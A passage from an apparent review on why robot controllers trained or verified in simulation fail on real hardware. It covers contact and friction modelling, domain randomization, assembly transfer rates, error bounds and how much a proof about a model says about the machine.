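The friction coefficient μ depends on the two materials. While the surfaces stick, the friction force F takes whatever value prevents sliding, up to the limit μ · N, where N is the normal force. Once they slide, F equals μ · N and points against the motion.

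A 5% error in the coefficient of friction, μ, can change the prediction of whether a pushed object moves. If a robot pushes a 0.2-kilogram puck sideways with a force of 0.8 newtons, the normal force equals the puck's weight, 1.96 newtons. If μ is 0.42, friction can reach 0.82 newtons, so the puck stays still. If μ is 0.40, friction can reach only 0.78 newtons, so the puck slides about 15 centimetres in two seconds.

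A controller with feedback can detect that the puck is stuck and push harder. But friction also determines how far the puck slides after the gripper stops. A puck moving at 0.5 metres per second slides a distance of v² / (2 · μ · g), which is 3 centimetres for a friction coefficient μ of 0.4 and 13 centimetres for a μ of 0.1. Peng and colleagues add that friction can vary a lot across the surface of a single object, so one coefficient may not be accurate even for a single puck.

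The normal force also changes abruptly, from zero before two bodies touch to whatever value keeps them from passing through each other. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes the graphs of both the normal force and friction laws as "infinitely steep". The graph of friction force against sliding speed, for example, is vertical at zero speed, because the force there can have any value between −μ · N and μ · N.

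With several contacts, the forces also depend on one another. Each contact can stick, slide or separate, so a hand that touches an object at ten points has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible combinations. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026), the hard part of the calculation is deciding which contacts stick, which slide, and in which direction.

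### Softened contacts

Training a network can take years of simulated time, so simulators need a fast answer, and many get it by relaxing the contact laws. In one common relaxation, a contact can slide only if it also separates:

separation speed = μ · sliding speed

If the friction coefficient is 0.4 and the simulator takes steps of 2 milliseconds, a block sliding steadily at 0.5 metres per second will float about 0.4 millimetres above the table. Beker and colleagues call this an artificial separation. It hardly matters for a puck, but some assembly tasks leave a gap of only 0.1 millimetres around a peg. The error shrinks with the time step, as Le Lidec and colleagues confirmed by simulating a cube dragged across a plane.

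Another relaxation replaces the vertical line in the friction graph with a steep slope, so friction grows with sliding speed. An object that should stick then creeps under a steady push.

MuJoCo, the simulator that Peng and colleagues used, softens its contacts. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that this softness is a numerical trick that has no physical purpose and makes the simulation less accurate. MuJoCo's developers disagree in *Computation*, a chapter of the simulator's documentation. They consider hard and soft contacts two different approximations of reality and point out that all materials deform a little, especially the soft parts with which robots usually touch things. A real object resting on a soft surface would rise slightly as it started to slide.

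The developers' argument works for a rubber fingertip if someone has fitted the softness of the simulated contact to that rubber, but it's much weaker for a metal peg in a metal hole, or when the softness was chosen to keep the calculation stable.

The relaxations also affect what a friction coefficient means. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes fitting three simulators to recordings of a tossed cube. The best-fitting friction coefficient was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Even with these values, the simulated cube was off by 13% to 25% of its width on average, and by 16 to 22 degrees in rotation. Entering a real cube's measured friction coefficient may therefore give a less accurate simulation than entering a physically wrong one.

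### Pushing a puck with a Fetch arm

Peng and colleagues used an arm with seven joints, and the network commanded a change in each joint's angle about 25 times per second. Cameras tracked the puck. An attempt succeeded if the puck ended up within 7 centimetres of the target, slightly more than the puck's radius.

During training, the researchers varied 95 properties of the simulator. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5 and its mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms. They also varied the arm's masses and joint damping, the table's height, the sensor noise and the time between commands, which served as a simple model of latency.

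The main network had a memory (an LSTM) because it wasn't given the puck's friction and had to infer it by pushing the puck. The researchers compared it with networks that had no memory, one of which received the last eight states and commands as extra inputs. They also trained versions of the main network with one property held fixed, and report only real-robot results for those. The real-robot counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and numbers of trials.

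| Network | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything varied | 91% | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Memory, arm masses fixed | not reported | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | not reported | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Memory, time between commands fixed | not reported | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Memory, no sensor noise | not reported | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| No memory, last eight steps as input | 87% | 14 of 20 (70%) |
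| No memory, everything varied | 83% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| No memory, nothing varied | 51% | 0 of 10 |

The 51% in the last row understates the transfer failure, because Peng and colleagues tested every network on varied versions of the simulator, even the network trained on only one version. That network presumably did much better in the simulator it trained on, which is the score a developer would normally see. It also had no memory, so the fairest comparison is with the other memoryless network, which trained with everything varied and succeeded in 8 of 12 real attempts.

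Holding friction fixed cut the success rate almost in half, though the size of this effect probably depends on the fixed value, which Peng and colleagues don't give. Fixing the time between commands or leaving out sensor noise reduced the success rate even more, but with so few trials, the difference between 5 successes in 17 and 13 in 27 could be chance. Timing and sensing therefore mattered at least as much as friction, even in a task that depends on contact.

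The simulation also modelled the arm badly. The researchers had done little calibration, and when they sent the same target angles to the real and simulated arms, the joints followed noticeably different paths. The complete failure of the network trained without variation therefore can't be blamed on friction alone.

The main network succeeded in 91% of attempts when the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced friction and changed how the puck touched the table. The network also corrected overshoots, and sometimes pressed on one edge of the puck to tilt it before sliding it into place. Attempts on the real arm lasted 200 commands, compared with 100 in a standard simulated episode, which allowed more time for such corrections and probably makes the transfer look slightly better than it was.

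### Turning a block in a robot hand

An object in a hand may have a dozen contacts, compared with one main contact for a puck on a table. At OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018) used a similar method to train a five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand. The hand had to turn an object on its palm to within about 23 degrees of a target orientation, and then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the object, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations. The researchers ran 100 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each task.

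| Task | Rotations in simulation, median (mean) | Rotations on the real hand, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked with markers | 50 (43.4) | 13 (18.8) |
| Block, tracked with markers, wrist locked | 50 (44.2) | 28.5 (26.4) |
| Block, tracked with cameras | 33 (30.0) | 11.5 (15.2) |
| Eight-sided prism, tracked with markers | 30 (29.0) | 5 (7.8) |

The limit of 50 rotations per trial makes the gap between the simulated and real hands look smaller than it is. In the first task, the ten real trials contained 188 successful rotations and nine failures, or one failure in about 22 attempts. If every rotation in simulation had the same chance of failing, an average of 43.4 would correspond to one failure in about 175 attempts. By this measure, the real hand failed about eight times as often as the simulated one.

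The policy was still a major advance for its time, but it depended on randomization. The researchers trained four more networks, three of them without one part of the randomization and the fourth without any. On the real hand, the fully randomized policy achieved a median of 13 rotations. The median fell to 8.5 without sensor noise, to 2 without varied physics, and to 2 without a group of effects that the simulator did not otherwise model, such as slack in the tendons, delayed commands and random pushes on the block. With no randomization, the median was 0. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization and 3 years without it.

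These tests don't isolate friction, because the researchers also varied the object's size, the masses, the joint damping, the motor strength and gravity. They varied friction by only 30% either way, far less than Peng and colleagues had. They calibrated the simulated hand by replaying a few minutes of finger movements, and the fitted parameters describe the joints and motors, not the friction between fingertip and block.

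The researchers name contact as one of the simulation's known errors. MuJoCo's soft contacts let two bodies overlap slightly, but the bodies keep their shape, whereas a real fingertip flattens against the block. The real hand also had screw holes that the simulated hand lacked, and the edge of an object sometimes caught in one. The hand did even worse with a ball, managing only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the researchers had not randomized how objects roll.

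The most common failure was dropping the object while the wrist tilted down. Locking the wrist raised the real median from 13 to 28.5 but left the simulated median at 50, so the wrist problem was almost undetectable in the simulated trials.

The hand's touch sensors might have helped detect slipping, but the researchers didn't use them because their readings depend on air pressure and temperature as well as force, which made them too hard to simulate.

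### Contact tasks in 2025 and 2026

Those two studies are old, but contact still causes problems. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes the success of simulation-trained walking robots, but calls manipulating objects inside a robot hand "challenging and not fully addressed". In assembly, results range from almost total failure to almost perfect transfer.

Two studies give simulated and real success rates for several methods. *CoRMA* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with an earlier one called FORGE on three tasks: inserting a peg, meshing a gear and threading a nut. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) introduces a method called PACE and compares it with three others on four assembly tasks, with 30 real trials per task.

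| Method and task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, peg | 79 of 80 (99%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| FORGE, gear | 80 of 80 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| FORGE, nut | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 0 of 20 |
| CoRMA, peg | 48 of 80 (60%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| CoRMA, gear | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| CoRMA, nut | 73 of 80 (91%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| PACE, average of four tasks | 96.0% | 93.3% |
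| Pose-based network, same tasks | 96.4% | 77.5% |
| AugInsert, same tasks | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Network without pretraining, same tasks | 51.2% | 7.5% |

FORGE's results on the peg and gear are among the largest transfer failures in any of these cases. A developer choosing between the two methods based on simulation results would have picked FORGE for both tasks, but CoRMA did better on the real robot in all three tasks. CoRMA's network estimates the type of contact, such as a first touch, guided sliding or a jam, from recent forces and movements, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

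It is unclear how much of FORGE's failure comes from contact. Wang and colleagues adapted it from a Franka-style setup to a Marvin arm, shifted the target by about 3 millimetres to imitate camera error, and counted a real run as a success only if a later probing step confirmed the insertion. They tested CoRMA under the same conditions, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but the drop from simulation to reality may have several causes. They warn that threading is the task most affected by mismatches in contact, motors, force sensing and the final check.

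In the PACE experiments, the pose-based network received the exact positions of the parts in simulation but had to use camera-based estimates on the real robot, which probably explains much of its drop from 96.4% to 77.5%. When the researchers moved a camera sideways by 2 centimetres, the pose-based network's success rate at meshing gears fell from 90% to 10%. PACE, which processes camera images and force readings directly, still succeeded in 90% of trials.

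The researchers also measured how well the simulator reproduced contact forces. They replayed 20 simulated movements on the real robot and compared the real and simulated sensor signals during contact, using a similarity score that is 1 for signals with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The raw force readings scored only 0.23, while features from a standard image network scored 0.69.

PACE deals with this by training its sensor-processing network to relate changes in images and forces to the robot's joint movements, which simulation reproduces better. After pretraining, the similarity rose to 0.64 for force and 0.91 for images. Without this part of the training, success in simulation fell by less than 5 percentage points, but the gap between simulation and reality grew from 2.7 points to 25.5. A developer who looked only at simulated results might have dropped this training as unimportant.

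In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand inserted parts less reliably as the fit got tighter. It succeeded in 10 of 10 real attempts with a clearance of 10 millimetres, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres and 6 of 10 with 0.5 millimetres. The researchers examined 18 failures from 60 real runs. The robot ran out of time in six, dropped the object during insertion in five and while turning it in three, and lost track of its position in four. They attribute most failures to the final contact, when the hand can block the camera's view and the simulated contact forces may be wrong.

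Policies trained in simulation can transfer well to real robots even when parts fit tightly. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy trained only in simulation, on a single hexagonal part. The policy succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not trained on. The project's policies worked with clearances as small as 0.02 millimetres.

Some tasks still expose specific errors in the simulator. *ExoStart* (2025) attributes its robot hand's lower success at installing a light bulb to a simulator that did not model the insertion accurately. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies all did well in simulation, but their performance varied widely on the real hand. The policies with more stable contact had a smaller gap between simulated and real performance. This makes sense because a firm grip keeps the contact forces well below the point of slipping, so an error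 in μ has little effect.

### A KUKA arm with a measured error bound

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) measured how far a real arm departed from its model, rather than varying the simulator, which is the usual response to an inaccurate one. They then designed a controller that tolerates a larger error than they measured. Their KUKA LBR4+ arm had to follow a moving target with its tip without hitting obstacles or itself. The arm moved through free space, so the task involved no contact.

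The researchers used a very simple model. It assumes that four joints deliver exactly the acceleration the controller commands, because lower-level software handles the torques. The researchers measured the model's error by recording sample movements and comparing the joint angles and speeds after each step with the model's predictions. The largest difference was 0.06 (in radians or radians per second), and they used a bound of 0.1 in the design to leave a safety margin. The error grew with the commanded acceleration, so a movement with higher acceleration than any they sampled could exceed that bound.

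The proof then tracks how errors build up. Let w be the largest error that can arise in one step, and let ρ, a number below 1, be the share of an existing error that remains after the feedback has acted for one step. After k steps, the total error is at most

w · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(k−1))

This sum never exceeds w / (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, for example, the arm stays within 2 · w of its predicted path. The controller, a robust form of model predictive control, plans paths that stay at least w / (1 − ρ) from every obstacle and limit, so the arm stays safe as long as the bound on w holds. In thousands of runs on the real arm, it never came close to hitting an obstacle.

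That controller solves an optimisation problem for every command instead of using a neural network, and it issued a new command only every 0.4 seconds. Nubert and colleagues trained a network on about 50 million examples to imitate a version that was ten times faster. To keep the learning manageable, they required this version only to stop the arm from hitting itself and left out the other obstacles.

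The proof can cover such a network by treating its imitation errors as another disturbance. The model's error and the network's error together must then stay below w at every step. In simulation, the network's error was small enough at only about 90% of the sampled points. The guarantee holds only if every point along a path passes, and if the points were independent, a path of 20 steps would pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that this is not good enough for a high-probability guarantee, so the proof does not cover the network that ran on the arm.

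The controller followed the target on the real arm, and the researchers observed no failures in the reported experiments. But it sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, which are among the constraints the proof is supposed to guarantee. The researchers attribute this mainly to strong feedback combined with measurement noise that the design had not accounted for.

The measured bound would also be far too small for a task like pushing or assembly. Suppose the controller commands an acceleration of 1 radian per second squared for 0.4 seconds while the arm is pressing against a fixed table. The model predicts a joint speed of 0.4 radians per second, but the joint doesn't move. That error is four times the bound, and it would not show up in free-space samples, however many were taken.

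## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main case from each of the seven groups.

| Machine | Kind of verification | Premise that failed | What happened on hardware | Reproduced later in simulation? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth-scale race car | Proof for ten of twelve networks | Every laser ray returns the true distance | 59 crashes in 240 runs | Yes, by removing five rays near the turn | Covering shiny surfaces; a denoising network, so far only simulated |
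| Wheeled indoor robot | Formal check of each network for specific faults | None, because the verifier had found the faults | The robot showed faults of the predicted kinds | Not needed | Keeping networks that pass; adding rules to training |
| Full-size car | Simulation-tested, with a search for failures | Unclear | One near miss in a test that was safe in simulation | Not tried for that run | None reported |
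| Quadrotor with rotor-thrust commands | Simulation-tested | Commands take effect at once | Researchers could not deploy it with 60 ms of latency | A simulated delay test had already shown the problem | Commanding body rates; in later work, running the network on the drone |
| Parrot Bebop quadrotor | Simulation-tested | The model contains every moment on the drone | It lost height and overshot its waypoints | Not reported | Estimating the missing moment in flight |
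| Crazyflie Brushless quadrotor | Simulation-tested, with a battery model | Unclear, but probably not the battery model | Larger errors than predicted on the fastest circle | No, replays left the cause open | None reported |
| Fetch arm pushing a puck | Simulation-tested | Friction, masses and timing have one fixed value each | No successes in ten attempts | Partly, since it also did badly in varied simulations | Varying 95 properties during training |

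The failed premise is known with any confidence in only four of the seven rows. The wheeled robot's faults were already in the model, and nobody has settled what went wrong on the test track or on the Crazyflie's fastest circle.

Engineers already knew about the effects behind those four failures, such as laser reflections and radio latency. Ivanov and colleagues explain that standard validation methods could have bounded the errors in the car's motion, but they didn't know how reflective the hallway's surfaces were. Kaufmann and colleagues had a more accurate aerodynamic simulator than the one they trained in, but it was too slow for training. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators rarely include batteries because the voltage depends on load, temperature and age in complicated ways. Engineers seem to leave effects out mostly because the effects take a lot of computation to simulate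 or are hard to measure. The difficulty is judging which omissions matter for a particular controller at a particular speed.

### Wider ranges and new terms

The failed premises fall into five groups: a missing state variable, a missing force or moment, wrong timing, a wrong contact law and a sensor that misreports. They differ in how much work it takes to fix the model. Write the model as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), θ)

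where x is the state, u is the command and θ is a list of parameters such as mass and friction. Training or a proof can cover a range of values for θ. Widening that range helps if some value in it makes the model behave as the machine does. If no value does, the function f needs a new term or the state x needs a new entry. For the toy robot that drives at a wall, varying the constant 0.1 covers worn wheels, but no value of it makes the rangefinder return 5 metres in front of a wall.

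Battery charge is a missing state variable, because it depends on what the motors did earlier in the flight. If the flight is short and gentle, training with a range of maximum thrusts may be a good enough substitute. Under heavy load, the voltage dips and recovers within seconds, which a constant maximum thrust can't reproduce. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues found that even their battery model needed another term for sudden increases in load. Adding it reduced the 95th-percentile error under high load from 162 to 84 millivolts. They varied the starting voltage in training but kept the battery's coefficients fixed, so their policies were trained on batteries at many levels of charge but never on an older battery whose voltage drops more under load.

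A parameter can represent a missing moment as long as the moment is roughly constant. The old model fixed this parameter at zero. A moment that changes as the drone accelerates and brakes needs a formula that depends on speed.

How to model latency depends on the simulator. If it already has a delay setting, the engineer can widen the range to cover zero to 60 milliseconds. Otherwise, the simulator's state needs new entries for commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect, which is three entries for a 60-millisecond delay at 50 commands per second. The controller also needs its recent commands as input. Kaufmann and colleagues gave their networks a record of recent states and commands, which contained much of the information the networks would have needed to allow for a delay if they had been trained with one.

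A range of friction coefficients covers a puck that is more slippery than expected, but not a screw hole that catches the edge of a block or a fingertip that flattens. A crude contact law can still be good enough for some tasks. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) describes a simple simulator for pivoting, in which an object turns between a robot's fingers and friction controls the motion. This simulator was better than high-fidelity ones for learning a policy for a real robot, because its designers built it around the main sources of uncertainty, including errors in how the robot carries out commands.

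The laser fault is the clearest case for adding a new term to the model, a separate event in which a ray disappears. When a wall at 0.75 metres reads as 5 metres, the error is 4.25 metres. For ordinary bell-shaped noise to cover that error at three standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.4 metres, which would make every reading useless in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. Proofs that tolerate disturbances have the same problem. Dawson and colleagues describe contraction metrics, which certify that neighbouring paths of a system draw together over time. These metrics guarantee that the tracking error stays proportional to the largest disturbance, but if the disturbance is several metres, the guarantee doesn't rule out the car hitting the wall.

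The distinction between a wrong parameter and a missing term isn't sharp, because one parameter can stand in for another effect. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where high mass and high friction both resist the motion. Pushing a 0.2-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 at a steady speed takes 0.78 newtons, as does pushing a 0.4-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. An engineer who fitted the model to slow pushes couldn't tell the two blocks apart. But to accelerate them at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.98 newtons for the first and 1.18 for the second. The wrong values therefore work until the robot moves faster than it did when they were fitted.

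Some failures belong in none of these groups because the test measured the wrong thing. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of learning-based robotics, uses the term "objective gap" for cases where meeting the success criterion in simulation doesn't mean the task would succeed in reality, such as when a part reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. The racing drone with overheating motors is similar, since its simulated tests left out current and heat.

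### Learned and conventional controllers

Conventional controllers failed in several of the same tests. Model predictive control crashed on two simulated tracks when it commanded rotor thrusts, and a certified linear controller failed in front of a fan, where the networks coped. When the Bebop was tested with an added weight, the same motor reached its limit under both controllers. The conventional controller crashed, but the network kept flying, partly because the network had no fixed path to follow and could slow down. But Ferede and colleagues had deliberately sped up the conventional controller's path until it crashed, and they didn't push the network to failure in the same way.

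The quadrotor benchmark allows a closer comparison, because both kinds of controller commanded thrust and body rates on the same drone. On the Random C path, the average error of model predictive control rose from 0.4 to 2.6 centimetres when Kaufmann and colleagues switched to the mismatched simulator. The networks' error rose only from 2.0 to 2.6 centimetres, so a developer might have concluded that the networks were more robust. On the real drone, however, the error was 14 centimetres for model predictive control and 47.8 for the networks. The real errors were nearly equal on the two slower random paths, where model predictive control had an error of 8.0 centimetres on both and the networks had errors of 8.1 and 8.6.

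Some evidence suggests that networks can lose more performance than conventional controllers when a real machine flies fast. But it comes from only one drone, and the conventional controller issued commands twice as often in the simulated tests.

Many other comparisons are hard to use because the researchers put more work into one controller. Kunapuli and colleagues list four earlier quadrotor studies that compared a learned controller with a geometric one, which calculates thrust and torque from explicit formulas. All four optimised only the learned controller for the task's objective. When both were treated equally, the geometric controller settled closer to the path, and the learned one recovered faster from a disturbance.

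A force left out of the simulation acts on the real robot whichever controller is running, so learned controllers don't seem inherently more exposed to missing physics. The extra risk comes from optimising hard against a model, which usually leads to commands near the motors' limits. A conventional solver that computes the fastest possible path has the same weakness.

### Training on a simulator's mistakes

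Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) warn in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained to exploit a simulator's errors may damage the robot. They call the underlying problem simulation optimization bias.

Some bias is almost unavoidable when policies are chosen by their simulated scores. Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good on the real machine, and the simulator misjudges each one's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest simulated score will look about 16 points better than it is. Training can produce a larger bias because, instead of sampling policies at random, it keeps moving towards those that score well, including those that do so because of the simulator's errors. Muratore and colleagues estimate the bias during training and use the estimate to decide when to stop.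 They report policies that transferred directly to two fairly simple physical systems.

The drone cases include the pattern expected from exploitation, in which simulated scores rise while real performance falls. The networks that overheated their motors followed this pattern when trained for longer. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring it with the correlation between policies' scores in simulation and in reality, where +1 means that the simulator ranks policies well and 0 means that it is no help in ranking them. For the racing drones trained with four levels of randomization, the midpoints of the published results give a correlation of about −0.5 for the 3-inch drone and −0.3 for the 5-inch one, though these figures are rough because each is based on only four networks.

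The most detailed recent evidence comes from learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict a robot's next state. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside 33 such simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and tested the policies in a separate physics model. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. Singh also made 18 copies of a published simulator whose policies did walk, and trained each copy a little further on data from the test physics. All 18 predicted the test physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

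A gap in the training data may explain part of this. The recording that Singh used to train the simulators from scratch contains 10,000 steps of walking and no falls, so the part that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. A policy could fall in such a simulator without losing any reward. But Singh used no hardware and tested the policies in a hand-built simulation of one robot with one gait. Some of the failures may also be ordinary prediction errors that the policies didn't exploit.

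The results show that a more accurate simulator isn't always better for training. Aljalbout and colleagues discuss work that supports the same conclusion, in which models accurate mainly around high-reward behaviour led to better control than models equally accurate everywhere.

### Recreating a failure afterwards

Researchers can often recreate a failure by adding its suspected cause to the simulator. Removing laser rays made the simulated race car crash, and delaying the velocity readings made simulated drones bob up and down like the real ones.

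It is not very surprising that a single change to a simulator can reproduce a real failure. The simulator was already good enough to train a controller that mostly works, so it may differ from the failed run by only one large error. The researchers also know what to look for, as the race car's team did from its scans. And many different faults can cause a crash, even one as crude as removing five random rays.

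If adding an effect to a simulation recreates a failure, the effect is enough to cause such a failure in the simulation. To show that it caused the real failure, researchers need a prediction they didn't build into the simulation, or an intervention on the real machine. They have both for the race car, where the simulated faults separated the fragile controllers from the sturdier ones, and covering the shiny surfaces prevented most of the real crashes.

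None of this helps much with the next effect, because researchers add a term to the simulator only after a failure shows the need for it. After the Bebop's researchers corrected for the missing moment, for example, they flew the drone faster and lost time to a motor response that the correction couldn't detect. The same laboratory's later racing drone flew faster still and overloaded its accelerometer. Each repair let the team operate closer to the machine's limits, where errors that had been harmless began to matter.

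Teams do get better at anticipating failures, because they can add other teams' failures to their own checklists. Several drone teams, for example, now measure latency before the first flight. But a checklist can only include effects that someone has already noticed.

### What the record hides

Nobody seems to have counted the failed transfers that researchers never published. Published failures often appear as baselines for a new method. The report that only one of dozens of early racing networks was controllable comes from a paper with a better training method, and the near-total failure of one assembly method comes from a paper that introduced a rival. The record could therefore omit many ordinary failures and make some published ones look worse than they should, because researchers may have spent less effort on the older method, as Kunapuli and colleagues found with conventional controllers.

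Researchers also choose which policies to test on the real robot. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew the policies that scored best in simulation among those that met their safety criteria. This is sensible and protects the hardware. But picking the policies with the best simulated scores tends to make the gap look larger, as in the calculation with 1,000 policies, and removing unsafe policies beforehand makes crashes look rarer.

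Few studies have enough repeated runs. Singh points out that with four independent trajectories, a standard exact test can't give a two-sided p-value below 1/8, however large the difference, so a comparison of that size can't reach the usual 0.05 significance level. Several of the physical tests in these cases had three to five runs per condition. Singh also lists nine claims he withdrew and the mistakes behind them, which is rare in this literature.

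Moving a controller from a simulator to a real robot changes many things at once, and so do many comparisons within simulation, including the main one in the rotor-thrust benchmark. Researchers then tend to list plausible causes without testing them. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the drone's larger errors in real flight to battery voltage and other properties of the drone. But both kinds of controller flew the same drone, so these causes don't explain why the networks' error on Random C was more than three times the conventional controller's.

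The usual way to look for a cause is to replay the same commands in the simulator and on the machine, which *Physical AI* recommends for problems such as overshoot, slipping and jamming. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error over T steps as

E = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

where s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states. A large error means that the simulator models the motion badly. A small one proves less, because a replay leaves out the controller's response to its sensors. The race car would probably have passed, since its steering commands led where the motion model said they would. Short replays can also be misleading. When Singh set the smallest 30% of one simulator's weights to zero, it kept 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% after two seconds.

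### How typical these causes are

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues includes all five groups of failed premises, as well as causes that none of the seven main cases clearly involved. Robot links bend, parts wear out, and heat changes how motors behave. Manufacturers build hidden filters into motor firmware, and laboratories add safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that are missing from the simulation.

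Neither the survey, which gives no frequencies, nor the seven cases can show whether latency, for example, spoils more transfers than friction. Three of the cases are small quadrotors, so problems with motors, air and batteries may be less common on other robots than the cases suggest. None of the seven is a walking robot, although walking is one of the areas where transfer has worked best. According to Singh, engineers close part of the gap between simulation and reality for ANYmal robots with a learned model of the motors. A table of factory cases would probably have more rows for contact, wear and heat.

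## How much a proof about a model counts as evidence about the machine

The ten race-car controllers with safety proofs crashed in 46 of their 200 real runs, and nobody has reported a mistake in the proofs. The crashes are consistent with the proofs, which guarantee safety only while the car behaves in ways the model allows. A proof provides no evidence that the car will behave that way, so engineers have to look for that evidence elsewhere.

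### Leaving the model

Call a run "outside" if at any moment the sensors, the timing or the motion do something the model doesn't allow, and "inside" otherwise. The chance of failure is then

P(failure) = P(inside) · P(failure | inside) + P(outside) · P(failure | outside)

where the vertical bar means "given that the run is". A sound proof makes P(failure | inside) zero, which leaves

P(failure) = P(outside) · P(failure | outside)

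If 10% of runs leave the model and 60% of those fail, 6% of all runs fail. Before the proof, an engineer might have estimated that 2% of the runs that stay inside the model would also fail, which would bring the total to 0.9 · 2% + 6% = 7.8%. The proof rules out those additional failures, so the estimate drops to 6%. A second proof about the same model doesn't change this estimate, even if it covers longer runs or a computer has checked every line. A proof of a larger safety margin is a partial exception, because a car that keeps further from the walls may survive more of the runs that leave the model. To get below 6%, engineers have to widen the model, make the controller more tolerant, or change the surroundings so that fewer runs leave the model.

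The proofs rule out any crash inside the model, so the race car must have departed from its model in every run where a proved controller crashed. This happened in at least 36% of those controllers' runs in the unmodified hallway and at least 10% with the shiny surfaces covered.

Taken literally, though, nearly every real run is outside. The toy robot's sensor model, y = x, is already false if the rangefinder is off by a millimetre. An exact model like this gives no guarantee at all about a real machine unless small errors have small effects, and that needs its own argument. For the toy robot the argument is short. Suppose each reading is off by at most e metres. From a distance x, the robot's next distance is at least

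x − 0.1 · max(0, x + e − 0.5)

If x is at least 0.5 − e, so is this number, so the robot never gets closer to the wall than 0.5 − e. If no reading is off by more than 20 centimetres, the robot stays at least 0.3 metres away. The proof covers ordinary sensor noise, and only something like a reflection causes an error too large for it.

### How far a verdict shifts the odds

Engineers rarely know either of the two probabilities. But if they have pairs of simulated and real results, they can work out how informative the simulated verdicts were. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which for a simulated failure is

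P(simulated failure | real run unsafe) / P(simulated failure | real run safe)

Multiplying the odds of an unsafe run by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the simulated result. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, 5 of the 8 runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 other runs were safe. A simulated failure was therefore about 4.7 times as common among unsafe runs (5 of 6) as among safe runs (3 of 17), and a simulated pass was about 0.2 times as common (1 of 6 compared with 14 of 17). If an engineer initially put the chance of an unsafe run at 10%, a simulated failure would raise it to about 34%, and a pass would lower it to about 2%.

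These ratios don't carry over to ordinary testing, because the researchers picked the tests by hand. Simulated failures accounted for 8 of the 23 track runs but only 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests. If the same proportions of unsafe runs (5 in 8 for simulated failures and 1 in 15 for passes) held for all 1,294, the ratio would be about 20 for a failure and 0.85 for a pass. A pass would then hardly count as evidence, since almost every test passes, including most of those that would be unsafe on the track. A pass is probably stronger evidence than this, because ten of the 15 runs in the "safe" group came from tests chosen for being close to failure, and ordinary passes are likely to be safe more often than 14 times in 15.

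The same calculation for the race car shows whether having a proof was more informative than having an easy proof. Here the ratio is for a crash, so a ratio below 1 is evidence that a run will be safe.

| What is known about the controller | Ratio, surfaces covered | Ratio, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| It has a proof | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| It has a proof with the widest slices (0.5 cm) | 0.93 | 0.52 |
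| Its training algorithm was TD3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

In the unmodified hallway, 40% of all runs ended in a crash. The rate was 36% for controllers with a proof, 26% for those whose proof was easy, and 17% for those trained with TD3. The ease of the proof therefore predicted crashes better than the verdict did, but the training algorithm predicted them better still and required no proof. Ivanov and colleagues tested only twelve controllers, so this ranking is uncertain. With the surfaces covered, none of the three helped much in predicting crashes.

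### What ten clean runs show

Hardware trials test the machine itself, but a few clean runs leave a lot of room for failure. The arithmetic is the same as for simulated runs. A failure rate of p gives a (1 − p)¹⁰ chance of ten clean runs, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. It takes 59 clean runs to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. At the test track's pace, 299 runs of a single scenario would take eight people about six days, not counting setup.

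The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the trial. Four race-car controllers were safe in all ten of their runs with the surfaces covered, but crashed in 6 of 40 runs in the unmodified hallway.

### One run can confirm a counterexample

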